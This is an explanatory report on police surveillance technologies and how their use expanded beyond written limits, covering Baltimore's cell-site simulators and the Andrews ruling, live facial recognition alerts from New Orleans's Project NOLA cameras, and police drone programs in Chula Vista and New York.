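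Baltimore used its simulators far more than its neighbors did. Cabreja testified in April 2015 that the department had used Hailstorm and similar devices about 4,300 times since 2007, roughly ten times a week. He had personally used them 600 to 800 times in the previous two years. Maryland's state police reported 50 uses in all of 2015, according to The Washington Times (2016).

The Baltimore cases contested in court mostly concerned violent but local crime. Cabreja was testifying about a carjacking and robbery in which his team had traced a stolen phone to a group home. In another case, police stopped Deon Batty as he got off a bus and found him carrying a phone that a robber had taken at gunpoint from a 77-year-old woman the night before. These few cases cannot show what the thousands of others were about, because defendants could challenge the use of a simulator only if they found out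 about it.

The logs that Capital News Service obtained from nearby departments give a better idea of the range:

- Howard County had used its device at least 129 times since 2011, most often in drug investigations. There were 41 of these, and they led to one arrest, though police meant some of them only to prepare wiretaps.
- Montgomery County reported 80 uses in the year to March 2016, of which 24 were for homicides and three for kidnappings. A spokesman said that it did not use the device for minor crimes.
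- Annapolis found its target in seven of 17 cases. In one of the failures, police were looking for whoever had robbed a delivery worker of 15 chicken wings and three subs, worth $56.77.

Agencies elsewhere looked beyond ordinary criminal investigations. 1619 Education reports that ICE used a simulator in Detroit to find and detain an undocumented immigrant, and that police in Miami apparently bought one to watch protesters. Annapolis listed crowd monitoring among the purposes of its program.

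Batty's public defender, Janine Meckler, argued that police were supposed to use the device for terrorism. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, knew of no case in which local police had uncovered terrorism with one. But it isn't clear that anyone had ever restricted the local devices to terrorism. Even the grant Harford County used covered "other threats". Use of the devices clearly moved from national security to street crime, but without a written limit on the kinds of crime, it is hard to say when a department first exceeded its authorized scope.

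### The agreement with the FBI

Police, however, cited national security as their reason for keeping the device secret. In August 2011, as a condition of buying Harris equipment, Baltimore's police and prosecutors accepted a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI. It barred them from revealing how the equipment worked, whether in warrant applications, in evidence to the defense or in testimony, without the FBI's written approval. The ban applied even under a court order, and they had to alert the FBI to any such order so that it could intervene. Prosecutors also agreed to seek dismissal of a case, if the FBI requested it, to avoid revealing the information.

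The Andrews case shows how this affected a judge's review. Police applied for a pen register order instead of a search warrant. A pen register order allows police to record the numbers a phone calls, and a Maryland judge could grant one on less than probable cause. The detective certified that police would learn Andrews's location from the numbers and subscribers in contact with his phone. The order mentioned a "cellular tracking device" but didn't say that police would imitate a phone mast and send signals into people's homes. EFF noted that police apparently had not told the prosecutor either. In January 2015, prosecutors told Andrews's lawyer that they had no information on how police had found him. The lawyer learned about the simulator that May, a year after the arrest.

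Police resisted questions in court. In Batty's case, a sergeant would not explain the stop because it "kind of goes into Homeland Security issues", so Judge Barry Williams excluded the phone from evidence. In November 2014, Haley cited the FBI agreement when a defense lawyer questioned him in a different robbery case. "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," Williams told him. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence rather than have him answer. The following April, Cabreja testified that he had ignored a subpoena to bring the device to court. He said he understood the agreement to require withholding evidence even when a court ordered its release.

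Legislators had the same difficulty. At a hearing in March 2014, a state senator asked a police sergeant whether Maryland's state police owned a Stingray, and the sergeant said that was classified. The state police had signed their own agreement with the FBI two years earlier.

An FBI spokesman told Capital News Service that the agreements protected the technology against countermeasures, and that the FBI neither banned all discussion nor told local police how to use the devices. The FBI controlled what police could reveal but let them choose the cases, which helps to explain how use could expand. A judge who understood the device might have refused to allow it for a stolen phone, or ordered police to delete bystanders' data. A legislature might have listed the crimes for which police could use it. Judges and legislators could not set such limits without knowing about the device, so detectives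 began using it in new kinds of cases without anyone having to approve the change. Secrecy was probably not the only cause, since Baltimore police began using the device about four years before the 2011 agreement.

Secrecy also weakened some prosecutions. Capital News Service found that prosecutors sometimes offered plea deals in otherwise strong cases to avoid discussing a simulator. In Prince George's County, a public defender received a plea offer after asking whether US Marshals had used one to find his client. The client, who had faced up to 25 years, got seven years for a probation violation and five for a weapons charge, to be served concurrently.

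### The ruling in State v. Andrews

On March 30, 2016, Maryland's Court of Special Appeals ruled that police need a search warrant, or a court order that meets the same constitutional standard, to use a simulator unless an established exception applies. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Andrews, said it knew of no earlier appellate decision holding that the Fourth Amendment forbids using a simulator without a warrant.

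The state argued that locating the phone was not a search. The court disagreed and held that people reasonably expect police not to turn their phones into real-time tracking devices. It found the pen register order inadequate because the order lacked the probable cause showing and the limits on the search that a warrant requires. Leahy also criticized the FBI agreement. A court has to weigh how intrusive a search is, and it cannot do that if police have promised not to describe the search.

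The court excluded from evidence the gun that police had found in the couch cushions. Police had a warrant to search the apartment, but the only ground they had given for it was that Andrews was there, which they had learned by using the Hailstorm. His arrest was still lawful because police already had a valid warrant for it.

A 2017 ruling in another Baltimore case limited the decision's effect on police. In *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, McDonald wrote for a 4–3 majority of Maryland's highest court, which allowed simulator evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on a pen register order, even if that order fell short of a warrant. The lower court had refused to apply this good-faith exception in Andrews's case. Under the exception, prosecutors could use the evidence at trial even if the defendant was right that police had needed a warrant.

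Andrews also sued the police in federal court, where a judge decided that the pen register order had amounted to a warrant after all. In 2020, six years after the arrest, an appeals court sent the case back because it could not settle the issues without knowing more about what the Hailstorm could do, according to Justia's *Andrews v. Baltimore City Police Department* (2020). By then the police had conceded that using the device on Andrews's phone required a warrant, as quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tells Baltimore PD To Start Coughing Up Information*.

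### Federal policies, state laws and the emergency exception

In 2015, before the Andrews ruling, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security began requiring their employees to get a search warrant before using a simulator, with some exceptions. Agents had to delete data as soon as they found their target, or at least every 30 days if they were trying to identify an unknown phone. Both departments also introduced audits.

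These internal policies did not bind local police, but state laws could. Capital News Service reported that California, Virginia and Washington passed laws similar to the federal rules. Maryland had acted in October 2014, requiring a court order based on probable cause for real-time phone tracking, but its law did not make police tell the judge that they planned to use a simulator. A bill to require that disclosure, limit data collection and mandate annual public reports failed in committee in 2016, after the state police testified against it. A state police sergeant described using a simulator to help find a 14-year-old runaway at the home of a 28-year-old sex offender. This example is a good argument for letting police have the device, but a weaker argument against making them report how often they use it.

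Homeland Security's inspector general later audited whether two of the department's agencies were following the rules, and published the results as *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (March 2023). One weak point was the handling of emergencies. The department's policy lets agents skip the warrant in urgent situations, but federal pen register law defines emergencies separately and still requires a court order within 48 hours, so an agent could follow the policy and still break the law. One of the audit's six recommendations was that ICE add controls to ensure its users could distinguish the policy's definition of an emergency from the law's. The inspector general lists that recommendation as open.

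"Not always" could describe a few missed orders or many, and the inspector general classed the full report as law enforcement sensitive. The audit is still good evidence that the agencies did not fully follow the rule, even though they had adopted it themselves and had more than seven years to get used to it. Having a rule also helped the auditors, who could compare what agents did with what the policy and the statute required.

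### Whether the warrant rule reduced use

The best local figures come from Baltimore County, which is separate from the city. Its simulator unit received 150 requests in 2014 and 99 in 2015, the first full year under Maryland's probable cause law, and the number of targets it looked for fell from 119 to 72. The law may have discouraged weaker requests, but these figures cover only two years in one county, with no comparison group, and the publicity about the city's 4,300 uses came in mid-2015. Police still found most of their targets in 2015 (63 of 72), though a slightly smaller share than in 2014.

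The technology blog Techdirt argues in *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) that simulators became much less common nationally and that federal and local warrant requirements contributed most to the decline. It also attributes the decline to changes in phone networks that made it harder for simulators to collect information, and to L3Harris, Harris's successor company, leaving the market. The Supreme Court required warrants for searching phones in 2014 and for long-term location records in 2018. Techdirt describes all of this as happening within a few years, so the effect of any one rule is difficult to separate from the rest.

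Police still have the devices. In 2025, Baltimore signed a one-year, $920,000 contract with Cognyte for a single simulator, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Baltimore Police Department*. *US police SUVs can sweep up every nearby phone signal* (Radauskas, July 2026) describes American police vehicles that carry the equipment. A purchase doesn't show how often police use a device or whether they get warrants. The bill that failed would have required annual reports, which might have answered this for Maryland.

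There is stronger evidence that judges now know what they are approving. The 2014 order for Andrews's phone let police track it for 60 days "without geographical limits", and the judge signed it without being given a description of the Hailstorm simulator. In 2026, a court refused federal officers' request to run a simulator continuously for a month.

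## Facial recognition: limits on paper and live alerts in New Orleans

Facial recognition software measures the features of a face in one image and looks for similar faces in a database. American police mostly use it after a crime to identify someone in a photograph. In New Orleans, a private camera network compared people walking through the French Quarter with a list of suspects and alerted officers to matches. Police used these alerts for two years despite the city's detailed limits on facial recognition. Baltimore, by contrast, had no written limit on the kinds of crime for which its police could use cell-site simulators.

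### One photograph or every face in the street

In a photo search, a detective investigating a crime submits a picture of somebody, usually a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with mug shots, driver's licenses or social media photos. The software returns the closest matches, and a trained examiner should then judge whether any of them shows the same person. Each search needs a request, so a department can require a case number, a reason and a supervisor's approval beforehand.

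In live scanning, software compares every face that passes a camera with a watch list, all day, and alerts officers to matches without anyone requesting a search. It mostly finds people police can already name, whereas a photo search is used to identify someone unknown. Officers also have less time to check a match, because the person may soon be gone. The number of chances for a mistake depends on how many people walk past, not on how many crimes police are investigating.

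No federal rules govern how local police use either method. Four states and at least 19 cities explicitly bar their police from live or automated identification, according to a trade group's count in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). Elsewhere, police had mostly avoided it. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), recounts that Tampa tried live scanning in 2001 and that the logs recorded many errors and no successful identifications from the police database.

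### From a ban to a list of 39 crimes

New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In November 2020 a local news site, The Lens, revealed that they had access to it through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, said he hadn't known. The next month the city council banned the technology by six votes to one, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*.

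Under the ban, no city official could "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" facial recognition or information derived from it, which seemed to cover searches by the FBI and the state as well. But the city could still use evidence from facial recognition if no city official had produced it, requested it or known about it.

The ban lasted 19 months. By mid-2022 New Orleans led the nation in murders, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). That July, the council voted 4–2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate violent crime. The new ordinance listed 39 crimes, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. It also lifted the city's ban on cell-site simulators.

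Two weeks later the council added what it called guardrails. The first draft required a judge's approval for every search. The council removed that requirement after the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had shown them how the technology worked, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The final version barred searches in cases about abortion or consensual sex between adults. It also required police to report quarterly to the council on each request and whether it led to an arrest.

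The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) turned these rules into a procedure. A detective fills in a form that names the crime and counts as a sworn statement. Except in an emergency, the detective must also certify that other reasonable means of identifying the person have failed. A supervisor approves the form and the department's intelligence unit checks it. The image then goes to a state "fusion center" in Baton Rouge, where several agencies share intelligence. Two trained examiners must agree before the center reports a match, and a match alone does not justify an arrest. The policy says police "shall not use facial recognition technology as a surveillance tool".

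The procedure rarely helped investigators. They complained that it took too long and often found no match, according to a federally mandated audit in 2023. By the spring of 2025, police records showed only one case since October 2022 in which it had proved useful and led to an arrest.

### Alerts from a private network

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It connects about 5,000 cameras, mostly on bars, shops, churches and homes whose owners volunteer to host them. In early 2023, after an $87,000 bequest from a local woman, Lagarde began adding cameras that could detect a person from about 700 feet away and match their face to a database (he has also dated the start to 2022). About 200 cameras can now do this. The city did not pay for the network or sign a contract with Project NOLA, so the expansion never needed a council vote.

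In 2023 Project NOLA said its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". Only people on its "hot lists" set off alerts. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) put their number at about 250, with hundreds of hits on a busy day. Government agencies were looking for some of them, and Lagarde had chosen others himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime.

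Until April 2025, alerts went to an app on officers' phones and gave the name and location of the possible match. The Post found that the cameras played a role in dozens of arrests. Project NOLA claimed at least 34 in Facebook posts. Nobody can verify that figure or say how many people the cameras misidentified, because the city did not track such arrests and the nonprofit published only some of them.

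A 2024 case shows what the network added to ordinary detective work. A detective investigating a snatched cellphone sent Lagarde stills from a city camera and asked for help finding the thief. Lagarde searched his footage by clothing, found clearer pictures of the man's face, and used facial recognition to get a name. The detective then found a man on social media with the same appearance and tattoos, and got a warrant. Lagarde added him to the watch list. A few days later a camera recognized him in the French Quarter, and police arrested him.

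The man pleaded guilty to theft, and the detective had checked the match before seeking a warrant, so facial recognition probably worked well here. But the police report said only that Lagarde had helped identify him, without mentioning facial recognition or the alert. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, pointed out that a private group doesn't have to share information about its matches, even if a defendant needs it in court.

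### Which rules the alerts broke

The written rules covered most of what happened, though some practices fell into gaps between them.

| Practice | Rule | Breached or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Officers received alerts from cameras that scanned everybody | Ordinance: no use as a "surveillance tool" | Breached, unless receiving an alert is not "use" |
| Project NOLA's software made the match | Ordinance: a still image must go to the fusion center, where two examiners must agree | Bypassed |
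| At least four people whom police arrested faced only nonviolent charges | Ordinance: searches only for listed violent crimes | Probably breached, though a charge can be milder than the crime police suspected |
| Police left the arrests out of their reports to the council | Ordinance: regular reports on use | Breached, if the alerts were "use" |
| A detective sent stills to Project NOLA | Police policy: a sworn form and a supervisor's approval for each face search | Disputed: a police sergeant said the detective asked only for video |
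| Project NOLA sent tips that nobody had requested | 2020 ordinance: exception for evidence the city neither requested nor knew about | Possibly avoided, but hard to claim once officers expect the tips |

Most of these answers depend on whether police "use" facial recognition when somebody else runs it. Jason Williams, the district attorney, who helped draft the 2020 ban as a councilman, told The Post that a call from Lagarde was no different from a call from "Miss Johnson looking out of her window".

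The comparison is reasonable for an unsolicited tip, since police cannot be expected to ignore a report of a wanted man because of how the caller recognized him. But officers had installed an app to receive the alerts, and in many cases they had gone to Lagarde first. The 2020 exception did not cover evidence that officials had asked for, or even evidence they knew somebody was producing. If the council kept that wording in 2022, the ordinance contradicts Williams's argument fairly directly.

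In 2022, the New Orleans council expanded the authorized use of facial recognition to include photo searches, but it did not authorize police to monitor streets. Use later expanded further in practice, with a supplier carrying out much of the expansion.

### A pause that left the tips running

Anne Kirkpatrick, who now heads the police, stopped the app alerts in early April 2025 after a captain raised concerns during a review. The Post had been asking for records since February and published its story in May. Kirkpatrick began a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts and how often the matches were wrong, and promised to "stop it, correct it" if police had gone outside the ordinance.

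The pause had a narrow effect. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. In September 2025 Lagarde was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In December he told NPR that he also sent the city's police "unsolicited" tips because he knew who they were looking for.

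Officers also kept asking for help. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained thousands of pages of police records. Stanley reported that emails in those records showed officers sending Lagarde photographs of suspects as late as November 2025. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Another officer asked for footage of a man, already in custody, wearing a particular bag before the robbery. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that sending such a request was not a "use" of facial recognition.

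Stanley infers that the practice was still going on in April 2026, but the emails end before then, and the ACLU campaigns against the technology. The emails are still good evidence that the pause did not end requests to Project NOLA. Under the department's reading of "use", the ordinance restricts little, because the official procedure is to send a photograph to someone else who runs the search.

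The council has neither approved live scanning nor closed the gap. In June 2025 two members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, introduced an ordinance to authorize live scanning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued against giving police more authority after they had broken what Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, called "modest restrictions". After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the proposal in August, citing a need to study its effects and a new state law on immigration enforcement. According to MediaJustice's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025), that law sets criminal penalties for law enforcement officials who decline federal immigration agents' requests for cooperation.

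Immigration enforcement also stalled the idea of a city-run network. Kirkpatrick prefers one because "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that no city ordinance could protect people if the state or federal government took the system over. She also thought the city had "defaulted to a private model" by doing nothing. A public system would be subject to audits and records requests, but other governments could also demand access to it.

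An undated draft of the New Orleans Police Department's policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, shows what the department wanted. It drops the line about surveillance tools and would let police use facial recognition to locate a missing person or someone with an arrest warrant, or to investigate any of the listed crimes. An outside body could run the searches under a written agreement. The draft adds protections, including a ban on use for immigration enforcement and a requirement for a lieutenant's approval in most cases. But peer review of matches, a fixed step in the 2022 policy, becomes something that "should" happen.

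Project NOLA has meanwhile kept adding cameras, according to *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (Current Affairs, 2026). Police may also gain another source of facial recognition, as *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security planned to issue it to local forces. However, New Orleans refused money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing in September 2026, according to *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026).

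### San Francisco, Austin and the borrowed search

San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, and Austin restricted it in 2020. The Post found in 2024 that officers in both cities had got around the rules by quietly asking police in neighboring places to run searches for them. The known requests were few, but they include only those that reporters could find.

Bans of this kind are hard to enforce because another department runs the forbidden software. An audit of the local department's contracts and computers would find nothing. The evidence is in emails between officers, or in the other department's search log, which the city with the ban has no power to inspect. Plate-reader networks have a similar weakness, since a local officer can run a search for an outsider.

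New Orleans was already sending photographs to the state before 2020, when its denials were true only in the narrow sense that the department owned no facial recognition software. The 2022 ordinance made this the approved procedure, with a form and a report that auditors could read, but an officer in a hurry could still call Lagarde.

### Detroit's limits on what follows a match

Detroit instead restricted what police may do with a match. In January 2020 its officers arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, based on a wrong match. Williams had an alibi, and Agaro notes that police never asked about it. He sued, and the city settled in June 2024.

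Under the settlement, police cannot arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match. They also cannot put a matched person's photograph in a lineup unless other evidence links that person to the crime. Without this second rule, a lineup could appear to corroborate a false match, because the software picks out people who look like the culprit and a witness may well choose the wrong person for the same reason. The settlement also required training and an audit of past cases in which police had used the technology to get arrest warrants.

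A federal court can enforce Detroit's terms for four years, so they bind the department more firmly than a policy its chief can rewrite. They do not limit the searches themselves. The New Orleans draft contains very similar rules on arrests and lineups, which suggests that Detroit's terms, or the reasoning behind them, influenced it.

Wrong matches have put other people in jail. Deputies in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, had Randal Reid jailed in 2022 for crimes in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The parish later paid $200,000, according to a factsheet from MediaJustice. The group also writes that Detroit's police confirmed that 96% of results are misidentifications. That figure is the police chief's 2020 estimate for relying on the software alone. It is a poor guide to accuracy because a photo search returns a list of candidates, most of whom have to be wrong.

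### Britain after the Bridges ruling

British police scan crowds openly, usually from marked vans. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after passing its cameras on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favor. It held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

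These objections would apply with more force to Project NOLA. Wollenweber told Stanley that its hot lists are "just whatever Bryan decides", and property owners decide where the cameras go by agreeing to host them. Lagarde sees the hosts as a safeguard because they can unplug a camera if he abuses their trust, but they are a weak substitute for an auditor. A bar owner who hosts a camera can't see who is on the list, and the people on it have no say in whether the camera is unplugged.

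The court did not forbid live scanning, and it accepted that the two uses Bridges challenged were proportionate. Police could therefore comply by writing better rules. The ruling made the practice more orderly and may have made it easier to expand. Live use has since grown well beyond its level at the time of the case, and in January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50. Big Brother Watch's *Mass facial recognition operation paused in US city* (2025) calls Britain the only place in the democratic world that uses the technology extensively.

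### Arrests and errors

The best figures supporting the case for police use of live facial recognition come from London, where the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live scanning in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. The force gives the error rate as a share of all faces scanned, about three in a million. The share of alerts that were false, about one in 200, matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, which is a worrying pattern, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference precisely.

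London's authorities say the program has never led to a false arrest. But Big Brother Watch objects that people the software misidentifies may still have to prove their identity to a police officer. The 962 arrests may also include people police would have found anyway.

Kirkpatrick's best example is the May 2025 jail escape. According to Axios, she said police had used facial recognition that day to identify one of the ten escaped inmates. Escaped prisoners are a strong case for live scanning because police know whom they want and need only a location. The 2022 policy does not clearly allow this, since it treats facial recognition as a way to identify unknown people. A short list of fugitives, with a court's approval for each name, would have met that need without scanning for the other 200 or so people on Lagarde's lists.

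Kirkpatrick told the council, "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert" (Biometric Update, *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*). According to Project NOLA, alerts had helped with 34 arrests, while the official procedure had led to one. Even if those figures are exaggerated, they probably reflect a real difference in speed. They don't show how serious the crimes were or how many stops ended without an arrest. An independent report on the 2025 New Year's Day attack, in which 14 people died on Bourbon Street, recommended drones and a better crime center but not facial recognition. By then violent crime, the reason for lifting the ban in 2022, had fallen to historic lows.

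### Axon's body cameras

Suppliers can also set limits. Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, announced in June 2019 that it would not put face matching on them, after its outside ethics board advised that the technology was not yet reliable enough. The company said it would not sell such a product "at this time", which did not rule out selling one later.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. The approximately 50 officers who took part received no alerts during the trial, and staff reviewed the matches afterward. Axon described the work as early research, not a product launch. The trial ended the company's six-year refusal to test facial recognition in the field, and no legislature or court had to approve the change.

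Live facial recognition on body cameras would let police scan faces wherever officers go, including inside homes. New Orleans's 2022 policy forbids police from running facial recognition on body-camera video to look for people with open warrants, but the draft revision omits that ban.

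## Police drones and robots: more flights, more tasks and the question of force

Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, and the drones can arrive before officers do. Other departments have copied this "drone as first responder" approach, and some now also fly drones over beaches, parties and protests. Ground robots have raised the harder question of whether police may use a remote-controlled machine to kill. Dallas police did so in 2016 without any policy on the subject. San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to allow it in 2022 and banned it a week later.

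### How Chula Vista sends a drone

When the Chula Vista Police Department (2026) announced its 25,000th drone mission, it explained that an officer called the teleoperator listens to live 911 calls from a control room. If a drone might help, the teleoperator can launch one from a rooftop, often before anyone has dispatched a patrol car. The drone climbs 200 to 300 feet, flies to the address and streams video to officers' phones and car computers. The teleoperator tells the officers what the camera shows, and sometimes tells them they don't need to come.

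The department's best example is from 2019, when witnesses reported a man waving a gun and a drone was overhead in about 90 seconds. The teleoperator saw him light a cigarette with the "gun" and was able to tell the officers this before they reached him.

The program has two full-time pilots, a sergeant and a lieutenant, and costs $1.5 million a year to run, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (2026), which reprints a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article. The department says it does not use the drones for patrol or general surveillance. Its spokesman, Manny Salazar, told the newspaper, "We only use them for high-priority calls." He also said that operators may not point the camera downward until the drone is over the call's location.

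### Flight rules that limited surveillance by accident

The first firm limits on the program came from aviation law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires pilots to keep their drones in sight, which would confine a police drone to the area around its launch site. In 2018 the FAA accepted Chula Vista's police into a federal trial in which they were the only law enforcement agency. In May 2019 it let them fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, up to three miles from the launch site. A second site that August extended coverage to a third of the city, including the areas that produced nearly 70% of priority calls. By November 2021 the drones could reach the whole city. In February 2025 the FAA opened airspace that had been off limits, and police began flying drones at the city's amphitheater during large events.

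Each of these approvals was an explicit decision that widened the program, but the FAA was assessing air safety: whether a drone might hit another aircraft or fall on somebody. The agency does not consider whether police should film another neighborhood.

For departments that came later, an FAA template introduced in 2023 cut the wait for a waiver from more than six months to a few days, according to Dronestagram (2023). The agency reworked the requirements again in May 2025 and approved 410 waivers in the first two months, according to Briefly's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2025). Some flights still need further approval, including routine flights above 400 feet (FAA, *Public Aircraft Public Safety Operation CoW COA FAQ*).

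About 1,500 police and sheriff's departments were flying drones by late 2024, 150% more than in 2018, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). As of 2023, most did not send them to 911 calls, but that use was growing (The Marshall Project, 2023). Oceanside, north of San Diego, started its own program in August 2025, inewsource (2026) reported. The FAA's slow waiver process had unintentionally limited police surveillance, and the agency could speed up that process without any city debating surveillance.

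### What the flight logs recorded

Since April 2021, Chula Vista has published a map and a short explanation of each drone flight, which makes its program unusually easy to study, and *WIRED* analyzed the records in 2024. By 2024, the drones had flown about 20,000 times, to calls ranging from noise complaints to homicides, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, police also used them to broadcast public health announcements to homeless encampments.

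*WIRED* analyzed more than 22 million flight coordinates, DroneXL (2024) reported. The average flight passed over 13 census blocks, home to about 4,700 people. Drones flew more often over the poorer, largely immigrant west side of the city than over the wealthier east side. The department attributed this to higher crime in the west. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose.

When a flight has no recorded purpose, nobody outside the department can check whether it answered an emergency call. The flight may still have been proper, since a pilot in a hurry may have left the field blank. The noise complaints cast doubt on Salazar's claim about high-priority calls, unless the department has become stricter since 2024. The figure of 4,700 residents is weaker evidence because it counts everybody a drone passed over, and only the video could show whether the camera recorded them.

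### The fight over the video

Arturo Castañares, who publishes the newspaper *La Prensa San Diego*, asked Chula Vista for all its drone video from March 2021. The city refused. The Chula Vista Police Department had stated in an early information sheet that drone video was generally part of the investigative record and so not available to the public. Castañares sued in May 2021, and the trial court at first sided with the city.

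In December 2023 a state appeals court ruled that the city could not withhold all the footage under the exemption for investigations. The opinion, available from California Courts, treats the question as new and sorts the video into three kinds. Police may withhold footage that belongs to an investigation file, and footage of officers checking whether somebody has broken the law, even if no file exists. The exemption does not cover footage from a flight that only finds out what sort of help a caller needs, though the city might have other grounds for withholding it, as the law firm LCW noted.

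Flights of this last kind match how the department had promoted the drones, as a way to see what a call required. But the department later argued in court that everything the drones recorded was part of a criminal investigation.

The state's Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in April 2024, according to another law firm, BBK. In May 2025 the trial judge ordered the release of some of the videos, Castañares's own newspaper, La Prensa San Diego, reported in *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025). The city also had to pay his legal fees. *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case, Leaving Framework* (McNabb, 2025) explains that California police must now assess drone footage case by case instead of refusing every request. This is a gain for outside scrutiny, but a slow one, since Castañares needed four years to get part of one month's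 video.

### New York's policy and New York's flights

New York's police department (NYPD) announced its drone program in December 2018, with 14 drones flown by one specialist unit. Under a 2020 city law, the POST Act, the department must publish a policy for each surveillance technology and add to it when officers use the technology for a new purpose. The drone policy allowed flights for search and rescue, hostage situations, recording crash scenes, and monitoring traffic and "pedestrian congestion" at large events, among other uses. It banned weapons and the use of drones for routine foot patrol or traffic enforcement. A catch-all category covered public safety, emergencies and any "other situation" in which the Chief of Department approved a flight.

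The department's inspector general, who works for a separate city agency, audited the program in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2024). The figures below up to September 2024 come from that audit, and the 2025 figures come from StateScoop and DroneXL (2025).

| Period | All flights | Catch-all category | First responder |
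|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 119 | 0 | none |
| 2022 | 136 | 5 | none |
| 2023 | 540 | 387 | none |
| January–September 2024 | 2,871 | 817 | 1,715 |
| January–June 2025 | 6,546 | 632 | most of the rest |

In 2023, 72% of flights fell into the catch-all category, which gives almost no information about their purpose. That share dropped to about 10% by 2025, mainly because the new first-responder program grew quickly. The first-responder label is more informative, but it covers everything from missing people to thefts. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against police surveillance, complained that outsiders can't tell how many flights answer 911 calls and how many patrol the city.

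Police announced some of the new uses. In August 2023, before a Caribbean carnival weekend, Kaz Daughtry, a senior official, told reporters that drones would respond to "non-priority calls and priority calls" and to complaints about large gatherings, including private parties in backyards. The policy's permitted uses do not include backyard parties, so the department would have had to rely on the catch-all. Other drones patrolled beaches for sharks and riptides. The transit police used drones to catch teenagers riding on top of trains, then showed the footage to the teenagers' parents.

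In June and October 2025, NYPD drones hovered over the "No Kings" protests, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P. Report Details Vast Expansion of NYPD Drone Program* (2025). The policy arguably allowed this, since a protest march causes congestion. But a camera that can measure a crowd can also record who is in it, and "pedestrian congestion" is a poor description of that use. Los Angeles has had a similar dispute. Its police flew drones more than 30 times during one protest against immigration enforcement in January 2026, according to LAist (2026), which described flight data that *The Intercept* had found on a public portal.

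The inspector general found clearer departures from the written policy:

- Only the specialist unit was supposed to fly drones, but the Transit Bureau, the counterterrorism division and several other units flew their own without its involvement.
- A commander was supposed to request each flight. First-responder pilots could launch on their own after hearing a 911 call.
- The policy did not mention that some drones could fly without a pilot's intervention, make three-dimensional maps, carry two-way audio or break a window to enter a building.

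It is unknown whether the flights themselves stayed within the permitted uses. In May 2024 the inspector general asked the police for the records of every deployment, but by the audit that December they had supplied only those of the Transit Bureau.

All ten of the audit's recommendations asked the department to update its policy, mostly to describe what police were already doing. The NYPD (2025) accepted all ten in its reply, and a new version of the policy appeared in February 2026. New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) lists seven recommendations as implemented and three as partly implemented. New Yorkers can now read a more accurate account of the drones, which is the purpose of a disclosure law, but the audit did not ask any unit to stop flying them.

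### Docks, automatic flight and the remaining pilot

Newer equipment automates more of the pilot's work. Chula Vista has a drone that is stored in a box and can take off, navigate and return on its own. New York owns six drones that can recharge themselves, respond to a security alarm and repeat a programmed patrol around the clock. The records the inspector general checked in 2024 did not show police using those features, but the department planned to have drones fly themselves to the coordinates of selected emergency calls.

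The NYPD's current policy (2026) lets drones circle a scene, follow a set route along a beach, and use object recognition to track a person or car during a chase, all under a pilot's supervision. A draft of the department's first drone policy had ruled out artificial intelligence and machine learning. After a member of the public pointed out that those terms had no standard definition, police deleted the statement from the final version, NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), when they could have defined the terms and kept the limit.

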